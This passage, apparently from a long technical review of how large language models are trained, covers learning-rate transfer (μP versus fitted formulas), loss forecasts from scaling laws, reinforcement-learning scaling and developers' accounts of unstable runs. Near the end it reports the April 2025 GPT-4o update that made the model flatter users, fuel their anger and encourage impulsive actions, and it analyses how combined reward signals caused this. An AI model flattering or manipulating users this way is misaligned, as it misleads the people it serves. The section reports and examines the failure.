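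Their result for attention is harder to interpret. Switching the attention rule alone made κ positive, whether they added μP's rule to SP or removed it from μP. But they widened their models by adding attention heads, keeping each head at d = 64. Dividing by d instead of √d therefore made the scores eight times smaller at every width, so this part of the experiment compared two constants rather than two ways of scaling with size. They also ran each configuration with only one seed.

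The findings on weight decay and on embeddings seem to conflict, but both may be right, because each team held constant what the other found important. Kosson and colleagues did not cut the embedding learning rate, with or without μP. Kalra and Barkeshli always cut the hidden layers' learning rate and raised those layers' weight decay to match.

They disagree about how much weight decay is needed. In the runs by Kalra and Barkeshli, the most stable combinations carried over well without weight decay, and no amount of it fixed the unstable ones. With training fixed at 10,000 steps, more weight decay made the predicted loss at large widths worse. When they trained larger models for longer, at 20 tokens per weight, it no longer did so, but κ rose to about zero as weight decay increased. Training this way makes the number of steps grow with the square of the width, whereas μP's derivation assumes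 that it stays fixed. Nobody yet knows the right rule for weight decay in that case, which is the usual one for large models.

Learning-rate transfer may also have other explanations. *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026) lists the loss function and normalization layers among the factors that affect transfer. It also connects transfer to the edge of stability, where sharpness settles near 2/η for learning rate η. In earlier experiments, networks of different widths settled at the same sharpness, which could be one reason the same learning rate suits them.

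### Fitting a formula instead

The main alternative to μP is to find the best learning rate for several small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the rate for the large one. The formula is usually a power law in the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. This method requires no theory of what happens inside the network.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted one for mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the weights are active for any one token. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, with seven learning rates on about 120 billion tokens each. For each size they extended the loss curves to larger amounts of data, then fitted a parabola to find the best rate. The result was

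best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. Going from 3 billion weights and 120 billion tokens to 12 billion weights and 500 billion tokens cuts it by a little more than half.

The formula holds for the batch size they used, 4 million tokens. Because the best learning rate depends on the batch size, some researchers fit both at once, which takes many more training runs.

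In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far a straight line fitted to small runs on a logarithmic plot can be extended to predict the best learning rate for larger ones. They trained models with 22 million to 707 million weights on 5 to 100 billion tokens. For large models and long runs, the best learning rate was higher than the line predicted.

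How much such an error matters depends on how much computation goes into the fit. For the 707-million-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, they extrapolated from runs of the same model on less data. With 13% of the computation of a full-scale search, the formula's learning rate was so low that training would need 17% more computation to reach the best loss. With 38%, training would need only 1.2% more. Even the smaller fit took as much computation as 1.3 complete training runs, since a full-scale search over their ten learning rates takes ten.

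The prediction improved greatly when they fitted the relative step size (the last column of the weight-decay table) instead of the learning rate. At the 13% budget, the penalty fell from 17% to 1.2%. They attribute the bend in the fitted formula to weight decay, through the same process that Kosson and colleagues found behind μP. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the starting weights take about 10,000 steps to shrink to a third of their size, and a lower learning rate makes this slower still. Long runs favour low rates, so their weights take more steps to settle, and a slightly higher rate than the line predicts shortens that period.

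### The two methods at larger scale

Zhou and colleagues then compared their formula with μP on models of 4 billion and 12 billion weights, training each on 500 billion tokens. They tuned μP on a model with 2 billion weights and added published rules for depth, weight decay and longer training. The formula gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-weight models scored as follows on two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, one in English and one in Chinese.

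| Method | MMLU (English) | CMMLU (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted formula | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| μP | 42.2% | 40.6% |

The comparison used one pair of models at each size, so gaps of one or two points could partly be luck, though the formula's lead at both sizes makes that less likely. It is also hard to tell which part of the μP recipe caused the weaker results. The 4-billion-weight test changed only the width of the model, but it relied on another paper's rule to extend training from 200 to 500 billion tokens.

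Zhou and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers and for the router, which chooses the experts. This brought no noticeable gain over one shared rate, which contradicts what Kalra and Barkeshli found a few months later. One possible reason is that Zhou's models used QK-Norm, an architectural change that rescales the numbers that go into each attention score. Their attention scores stayed stable under SP as the models grew. The scores blew up, as the 2022 theory predicted, when the researchers calculated them without QK-Norm. Nobody has tested whether QK-Norm explains the disagreement over embeddings.

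μP-style rules can work for mixture-of-experts models. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, derived rules for width, depth, and the number and size of the experts. The best settings stayed nearly the same from 51 million to 2 billion weights, as long as the share of active experts didn't change. With a smaller share, each expert would see fewer tokens per batch. Those runs used only 1 billion tokens, though, a five-hundredth of what Zhou and colleagues used. If μP's assumptions hold mainly at the start of training, it should do best in short runs. Jiang and colleagues also got good results from the same settings in longer runs, but other settings might have done better.

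### What DeepSeek and Moonshot used

Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that used variants of μP, and they see signs of it in Grok-2's released configuration files. The reports on two Chinese model families describe a different kind of transfer, from one optimizer to another.

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its trillion-weight model, describes training with a version of Muon. For a square layer of width n, Muon's raw update changes a typical weight by 1/√n. Moonshot multiplies the update by 0.2√n, so that the typical change is 0.2 times the learning rate at every width. AdamW's updates are about the same size, and Zhou and colleagues also measured them at 0.2 times the learning rate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same adjustment with 0.18 in place of 0.2, and explains that its purpose is to reuse the AdamW learning rate.

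This adjustment doesn't replace μP, because it keeps the change to each weight the same at every width, whereas μP's rule for Adam would shrink it in proportion to 1/width. Someone still has to find the right learning rate for a model of a given size.

The learning rates are similar across models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a peak learning rate of 0.0002 with batches of up to 94 million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 0.00026 with batches of 101 million. Kimi K2 trained at a constant 0.0002 for its first 10 trillion tokens, according to *kimi K2*, a secondary summary. This could be because the models need similar rates or because developers start from one another's settings.

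DeepSeek also varies training settings by layer. It trains V4's embedding and output layers with AdamW and most of the rest with Muon, and in V4.1-Flash it trains one module, Engram, at five times the normal learning rate.

Moonshot did carry some choices up from small experiments. With the number of active weights held constant, adding more experts kept lowering the loss. The company settled on 384 experts with eight active at a time. A model with eight experts for every active one would have needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same loss. Small runs also showed that doubling the number of attention heads would lower the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot had to judge whether that improvement was worth an 83% increase in the computation needed to run the model on long texts, and decided it was not.

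### A rule that works for other reasons

μP does fairly well on two of the four tests from the first section. It predicts a good learning rate before the large run, at least within the range that people have checked, and a beginner can apply it from a table. It does worse on the fourth, which asks whether the explanation shows when the method will fail.

Learning rates carry over badly in long runs if the weight decay is left unchanged, even though the derivation of μP supports leaving it unchanged because it calls for smaller relative steps in wide networks throughout training. The derivation also suggests that all four differences between μP and SP matter, but in one careful set of experiments a single one accounted for nearly all of the benefit. QK-Norm removes one of the problems that μP was meant to solve, which the derivation would not lead one to expect.

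The derivation produced rules that nobody had found by trial and error, and it seems to be correct about the first part of training. But the evidence that μP works in long runs with large batches comes from experiments, so it covers only the conditions they tested. The fitted formulas have the same limitation, and they became inaccurate when tested beyond the range of the original fit.

A developer can check the predicted learning rate on a smaller model before the final run. Training a model with a tenth of the weights on a tenth of the data takes about 1% of the final run's computation. Trying five learning rates around the predicted one at that size takes about 5%, and would show whether the rule behind the prediction has already started to fail.

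## Forecasts of training results checked against the outcome

Developers can also use the small runs that help them choose a learning rate to forecast the large model's final loss. A forecast made before the large run ends is a direct version of the first of the four tests, which is whether someone can predict the result in advance.

### Fitting a loss law

The usual formula, which researchers at DeepMind popularized in 2022, is

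L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the final loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. To fit the formula, researchers train many small models with different values of N and D. A program then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses.

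Suppose the search gives E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 1,500 and a = b = 1/3. These values are invented but realistic. The team has trained models of the first two sizes below and wants to predict the loss of the third.

| Weights | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 billion | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| 8 billion | 216 billion | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.15 |
| 64 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1.925 |

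Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row takes 64 times as much as the one above it. Each 64-fold increase halves the part of the loss above the floor, and another would lower the loss by only 0.11.

The floor is hard to estimate from small runs. With a floor of 1.5, exponents of about 0.25 and suitable values of A and B, the formula matches the first two rows exactly and differs from the original by less than 0.01 at sizes in between. That is little more than the variation between seeds in some small language models. But the difference increases for larger models. The forecast is 1.88 instead of 1.93 for 64 billion weights, and 1.73 instead of 1.81 for 512 billion.

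Leaving out the floor is worse. In one test in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion weights.

The small runs also need to vary in how many tokens they use per weight. Every row of the table has 27 tokens per weight, so the fit would be equally good if the 0.40 and the 0.50 in the first row were swapped. For a model with 1 billion weights and 270 billion tokens, the two versions would give 2.33 and 2.39. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) is about this problem.

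The error bars on such forecasts are often too narrow because they don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* reports a simulation in which standard 95% intervals contained the true results at larger scales only 61% of the time.

### Forecasts made in advance

The best-known early forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had made the prediction shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and described it as highly accurate. But it announced the forecast together with the result and did not publish the model's size or training data, so outsiders could not check the claim.

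Marin, an open project that trains language models, publishes its forecasts before the results are known. Its Delphi suite consists of 88 models that share one recipe. According to the documentation page for one of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%. That model has 25 billion weights, and training it took 300 times as much computation as making the forecast.

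The 0.2% figure is for a single run. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting Delphi's seven largest runs and gives the average error of the team's own forecast as 0.018, or 0.6% to 0.9% if the losses were between 2 and 3. A plain fit of the formula above to the 81 smaller runs missed by 0.149 on average, about eight times as much. Even with a regular recipe and plenty of data, the forecast depended heavily on how people made it.

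Marin then trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with 129 billion weights and one with 67 billion. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that both finished within 1% of their target loss.

The project's biggest test so far is a model with 535 billion weights, which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. About two weeks into the run, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was matching the predictions. The public forecast came from runs 300 times smaller. However, the team planned to improve the recipe during training, so Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance. This makes the test weaker, because a result much better than the forecast would not count against the forecast.

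The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the formula to small models trained on particle-collision data. The researchers then trained five larger models, whose losses differed from the predictions by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

A forecast error of 1% in the loss can correspond to about 20% of the computation, by the estimates that Qiu and colleagues cite. At that rate, the 1.1-fold speedup that Wen and colleagues measured for Muon on their largest models would change the loss by only about 0.5%. A run could therefore land within 1% of its forecast even if a better optimizer would have saved a tenth of the computation.

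AI models can make such forecasts too, without being given a formula. In one example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 saw the first fifth of a training run and its settings, and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.045. With only the loss curve, its error was 0.58. The settings helped a great deal, at least in this run.

### The conflicting laws of 2020 and 2022

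A scaling law can also guide how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data, but the two most influential papers gave different answers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most extra computation should go into bigger models. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate, which means about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computation. Developers who had followed the first law had made their models too large and trained them on too little text.

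Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount how later researchers traced the conflict to details of the setup. Porian and colleagues identified three:

- **Counting weights.** The 2020 law left out the embedding layer, which makes up much of a small model. Suppose a small model has 10 million weights plus 25 million in its embeddings, and a large one has 10 billion plus 500 million. The large model is 1,000 times as big by the first count but only 300 times as big by the second.
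- **Warm-up.** If the learning rate always takes the same number of steps to rise, the warm-up uses up much of a short run. At small budgets this favours models small enough to train for many steps, while at large budgets it hardly matters. The best model size then seems to grow faster with the budget than it really does.
- **Tuning.** The best settings change with size, so using the same ones everywhere handicaps some sizes more than others.

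Lourie and colleagues then tested which choices matter most for predicting the loss. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on models with up to 268 million. Six ways of counting the weights all gave reasonable laws. This doesn't necessarily contradict Porian and colleagues, since a different count may barely change the predicted loss but change the recommended model size.

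Tuning mattered far more. The scaling law was not visible with four random configurations at each size, too noisy to estimate with 16, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Sixteen random trials of the smaller model therefore have about the same chance of finding a good configuration as four trials of the larger one (73%). Giving every size the same few trials tends to underrate the small models, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic.

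The 2022 law was also flawed, because the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published from fitting the formula above did not agree with the results of their two other methods. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in the paper and repeated the fit. The estimated floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, and the other constants changed as well.

The difference affects how to plan a training run. DeepMind had used its findings to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the same computation, the published constants imply that the best choice is about 32 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens. The corrected ones imply about 73 billion and 1.3 trillion, close to what DeepMind did. The Epoch AI team also calculated that error bars as narrow as the original ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done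 fewer than 500. One of the 2022 paper's authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early.

The losses in the underlying runs still followed a fairly regular pattern. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* refitted the recovered data, using 221 runs with up to 4 billion weights to predict the losses of 24 larger ones. The average error was 0.79% or 1.34%, depending on the formula. These predictions were made after the results were known, so they are weaker evidence than Marin's.

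### From loss to abilities

Most users care about what a model can do, and abilities are harder to forecast than loss, partly because a task can require many tokens to be right at once. Suppose all 20 tokens of an answer must be right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the full answer right about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% when per-token accuracy is 90%, 36% when it is 95%, and 82% when it is 99%. Steady progress on single tokens can therefore look like no progress on the task, followed by a sudden jump.

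In the Delphi suite, benchmark scores stay near chance up to a certain amount of computation, even though the probability the model gives to the right answer is already improving. Marin therefore forecasts scores in two steps. It first predicts a gradual measure, such as that probability, and then converts it into a benchmark score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models.

Researchers disagree about how often tasks follow a predictable curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which models improve steadily, stop improving or get worse as they grow. It therefore trains a neural network to predict the scores instead of using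 a fixed formula, which reduced the error by 44% on average over 66 tasks compared with the usual S-shaped curves.

By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a formula with two constants describes benchmark accuracy well for models with up to 17 billion weights, as long as the number of tokens per weight stays the same. The two results can both be true because the 39% comes from data gathered under many conditions and counts only linear trends, whereas the formula describes models trained under controlled conditions. A developer who keeps the recipe fixed has reason to expect benchmark accuracy to follow such a formula.

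The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how much more computation the target model uses than the smaller models behind the forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how well smaller models predict the rate at which a 12-billion-weight model solves problems. The forecasts were useful only when at least one of the smaller models was trained with about a hundredth of the target's computation or more. Marin's loss forecasts span a gap in computation three times as large.

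Most people use models that have been through post-training, a stage that a forecast for the pretrained model doesn't cover. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites findings that models with similar amounts of training computation can differ widely in ability, because post-training brings out abilities to different degrees.

### Reinforcement learning

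In October 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues called the scaling of reinforcement learning for language models "more art than science" in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for scaling laws closer to those of pretraining. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the pass rate, the share of correct attempts on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

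A pass rate can't exceed 1, so they fitted a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fitted a curve to the pass rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The pass rate followed the prediction closely and levelled off near 0.65, compared with a predicted ceiling of 0.645. The paper also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger mixture-of-experts model's training to predict its progress up to 45,000.

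The second half of such a run is easier to predict because the pass rate changes little. For example, with a starting pass rate of 0.25, a ceiling of 0.65, a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, the pass rate rises only from 0.62 after 50,000 GPU-hours to 0.63 after 100,000. The forecast also covers only a doubling of computation, while Marin's covered a factor of 300. But the shape of the curve still mattered. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Leaving out more of the early training lowered the ceiling to 0.74.

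Khatri and colleagues also used the curve to test whether each training choice raised the ceiling or only helped the model reach it sooner. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised it. So did replacing the baseline's loss function, DAPO, with either of two newer ones. Different ways of averaging the loss or rescaling the rewards mostly affected speed. They classed the choice of problems as mostly affecting speed too, although in their own test, dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the ceiling.

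Some methods did better early in training but reached a lower peak performance. Small batches were one example, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong batch size.

The most striking change was using 32-bit precision in the network's last layer. This reduced the rounding mismatch, described earlier, between the program that generates answers and the one that calculates updates, and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the final recipe had ceilings within 0.02 of each other, so the gain is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

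Yet the same precision fix made little difference in the 8-billion-weight model once the team had made all their other improvements. Going back to the older loss function also left the ceiling about the same but made training less efficient. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and the effect of one change can depend on the others. Khatri and colleagues kept the fix because it still helped the larger model.

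The forecasts worked for stable recipes, and stability was one of the reasons for choosing a recipe. The original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers exceeded the length limit. An unstable recipe like this might never reach the ceiling estimated from the early part of its run.

Later work has begun to predict good settings as well as results. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models to find how many attempts a model should make at each problem before an update. The best number rose with the computing budget and then levelled off. In one case it stayed at 512, although they tested up to 2,048. The exact number depended on the model and the problems, so someone with a new model would still have to run some trials.

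Cheng and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size worked better than keeping it constant or raising it in proportion to the batch size, which agrees with the theoretical rule for Adam. Two common methods for stabilizing training helped on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues had to resolve this before they could see any regular trend.

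Large developers also report regular progress. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes long, log-linear improvement during reinforcement learning, so each doubling of computation adds about the same amount to the pass rate. This can't continue forever because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but the trend may be the middle of an S-shaped curve, which looks much the same.

### Choosing between recipes

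A successful forecast shows that a training recipe gives predictable results over the range tested. It doesn't explain why the loss falls at the predicted rate, because the constants are measured rather than derived from a theory of learning. This makes it hard to know in advance when the pattern will stop holding. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that a change in the data or the optimization can change the curve itself.

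This gives developers a reason to stick with what they have. Dial explains that Marin's evidence of stability from earlier runs would not have carried over to a very different architecture, so such an architecture needed a bigger advantage to be worth using. That is sensible for an expensive run with a deadline, but a better recipe may go untried because nobody has a forecast for it.

Comparing two forecasts is riskier than making one. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, for example, Lourie and colleagues compared language models with normalization layers before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They trained hundreds of small models of each kind, using about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion weights. Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the curves crossed at larger sizes, putting post-norm ahead. When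 they assumed both designs had the same floor, pre-norm stayed ahead.

Separate samples of 128 runs at each small size gave very different floors, so the data could not settle which assumption was right. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune at every size and did better where they had measurements. The field had made the same choice years earlier, when a theoretical analysis settled the matter after nearly three years of conflicting experiments by showing that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training.

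## Developers' accounts of large training runs

A training run can finish close to its forecast loss even if engineers had to rescue it dozens of times. They describe these rescues in logbooks, technical reports and post-mortems. Like a medical case report, an account of a single run can't show how common a problem is, or whether the run would have recovered without intervention. Developers also choose which runs to write about, and successful ones are probably overrepresented.

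### Keeping OPT-175B running

In late 2021, Meta began training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that was meant to roughly match GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company released its full logbook so that other researchers could build on the work. The log has 114 pages and the run took 63 calendar days, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the project. The notes estimate that the computers spent only 52% to 59% of that time on training, so the run included about 33 days of computation.

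Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that broken hardware caused many of the interruptions to their training run. They count at least 35 manual restarts and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. When the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the run), lowered the learning rate and continued.

The engineers used two warning signs to choose which checkpoint to restart from. The model used 16-bit numbers, which can round very small gradients to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a large factor and reduced that factor whenever the gradients became too large for the format. When training diverged, the factor tended to collapse to zero and the activations in the last layer tended to grow sharply. The engineers therefore restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

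The developers tried several other remedies during the run. Early on, a stricter cap on the size of the gradient helped. Resetting the factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Progress stalled when they switched from AdamW to plain SGD, so they switched back.

The team succeeded in training the model, but its account doesn't show which remedies were necessary. It also doesn't establish what caused the divergences, because the warning signs could have been symptoms rather than causes. The planned learning rate may have been one cause. In Meta's series of models, the rate stayed the same or fell as size increased, except at the last step, when it rose from 0.00008 for the 66-billion-weight model to 0.00012 for OPT-175B. A lower rate from the start might have prevented some of the trouble, but nobody trained the model again to find out.

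*Interactive Training* (2025) proposes software for adjusting runs during training. It acknowledges that different experts might intervene differently and produce different models. The software records every intervention so that others can replay the run. Repeating OPT-175B's training would require such a record, because the engineers on duty changed the planned settings during the run.

### Loss spikes

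A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during an otherwise steady run. Google saw about 20 of them while training PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model it described in 2022. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it.

PaLM's recovery doesn't prove that skipping data was the right fix. Some spikes go away on their own, as all those in the *COPUS* experiments did within a few steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-weight Ling model, distinguishes these narrow spikes from wide ones, which last longer and can push benchmark scores down to nearly random levels. Engineers who roll back after a narrow spike will see a recovery that would have happened anyway.

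The Ling team found spikes hard to eliminate. Its software skips the affected update and puts the data back into a later batch. The report attributes spikes to an unlucky match between certain data and the optimizer's current state. If that is right, reusing the data makes sense because it should be harmless later.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested data skipping on small models. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 steps, the software skipped the batch and restored an earlier optimizer state. The spikes came back later. In another test, a model with 162 million weights spiked with one random seed but not with another. The paper suggests that the fault lies in the weights and the optimizer state, so removing data does not fix it. PaLM was more than 3,000 times as large, so the result may not apply to it,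 but its 20 spikes are what one would expect if skipping batches only postponed them.

The most detailed recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. Despite the name, it is not one of Moonshot's Kimi K2 models. A program monitored the loss and normally restarted the run from the latest checkpoint after a spike. In 40 cases the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint instead.

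The program could not get through one stretch of training without help. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, which is worse than random guessing, and the run restarted from step 199,500. After more spikes, the loss jumped again near step 200,520. The program restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times and ran into problems each time. Training got past this point only after restarting from step 200,000.

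The team deliberately set no limit on such repeats, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. In one case, training kept failing when restarted from about 20 steps back but worked from about 500 steps back. This fits the idea that the saved weights or optimizer state were already unstable, but one case can't confirm it.

Restarts also make the published loss curve look smoother than the training was. The team later discarded the stretches of training that contained 69% of the unstable episodes in the first phase and 35% in the second. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier open model, also counts spikes in discarded stretches and finds that the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. Comparing the stability of two models by their final curves could be misleading, because one team may have discarded more.

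### Looking for the cause

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a more systematic investigation of spikes in the training of MIST, a group of models for chemistry. The developers varied the possible causes in separate experiments. The spikes appeared with different ways of splitting molecules into tokens and different orderings of the data, and the developers couldn't trace them to any particular example. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but gave a worse final loss.

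The team solved the problem by switching to the pre-norm design, which most language models already used, and lowering β₂, the Adam setting that controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimizer's updates. The corrected run included both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Theory can explain some spikes in very small models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a spike in a model with only two weights, whose product has to match a target. If the target is 1, the loss is zero when both weights are 1, where the curvature is 2, and also when they are 3 and ⅓, where it is about 9.1. With a learning rate η of 0.95, the stability threshold of 2/η is about 2.1, so a run that starts where the curvature is higher overshoots and the loss spikes. The overshooting can also move the weights to a flatter region, where they settle.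 In the paper's example, the loss rises tenfold within two steps and the run settles at a curvature of 2.01.

This is closely related to the edge of stability, and it suggests that some spikes are harmless or even useful. But the paper lists as an open question whether the spikes in large pretraining runs have this cause. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls direct experiments on instability in such runs unfeasible because of the cost. It reports an experiment on a small model that was deliberately made unstable. Training was then restarted from the averaged weights of three checkpoints from before the collapse. It got past the spike and continued along its original course. This result is useful, but averaging is another remedy that works without identifying what causes the spikes.

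### Attention scores in Kimi K2

When Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, the attention scores kept growing. The model converts scores into shares of attention by exponentiating them, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much attention. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how such growth can concentrate attention too narrowly and lead to spikes in the gradient.

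Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the scores. Each score is the product of two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Moonshot set the limit for scores at 100, so if the highest score in one part of the attention layer reached 400, QK-Clip would halve the weights behind both lists to bring it back to 100. Moonshot reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

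In this case the engineers knew which quantity was growing and capped it directly, which is better than restarting the run and hoping the problem doesn't return. But later work shows that the rule sometimes needs adjusting. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that was also trained with Muon and QK-Clip, but in which several queries share the same keys. In early trials, the clipping repeatedly shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they were close to zero. The developers had to change how the rule divided the shrinking between queries and keys.

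High scores aren't always dangerous either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of up to about 4,800 in an ordinary model with 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning with AdamW or Muon changed the maximum by no more than 1%, so the model didn't need clipping. Growth in the scores may be more worrying than their size. QK-Norm, described earlier, may also make clipping unnecessary.

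### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Post-training can go wrong while all the usual measurements look good, which makes its failures harder to notice than a loss spike. OpenAI discovered this in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

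OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the update. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several signals into the reward for an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes to how user feedback, memory and recent data were handled. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

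Changes that are harmless separately can reverse a model's preference when combined. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer a reward of 1.00 and a flattering one 0.70, and each of two changes adds 0.16 to the honest answer's reward and 0.36 to the flattering one's. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, 1.16 to 1.06, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.42 to 1.32.

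| Training rewards | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal alone | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| With the first change | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| With the second change | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| With both changes | 1.32 | 1.42 |

Testing one change at a time would show that the honest answer always wins. The example also shows that such a failure requires only a combination that nobody tested for the right behaviour.

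OpenAI's automated tests of the combined update generally looked good before its release, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the model. But none of the tests that informed the release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences, so it probably shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the numbers were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

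This case is relevant to the debate over art and science because the testers' informal judgment was right and the measurements were wrong. It doesn't show that informal judgment is generally better, since nobody has published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI's diagnosis is also uncertain. The company called it an early assessment, and the post-mortem reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

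Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. These measures should catch the same failure if it recurs, but are less likely to help with a kind of bad behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

Engineers have also collected post-training failures in lists searchable by symptom. *What Broke & Why* indexes 17 numbered training failures, including a growing preference for long answers and a collapse in their variety. It describes the index as useful "at 2 a.m." Such a list is practical, but it doesn't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

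### Experiments on a model's conduct

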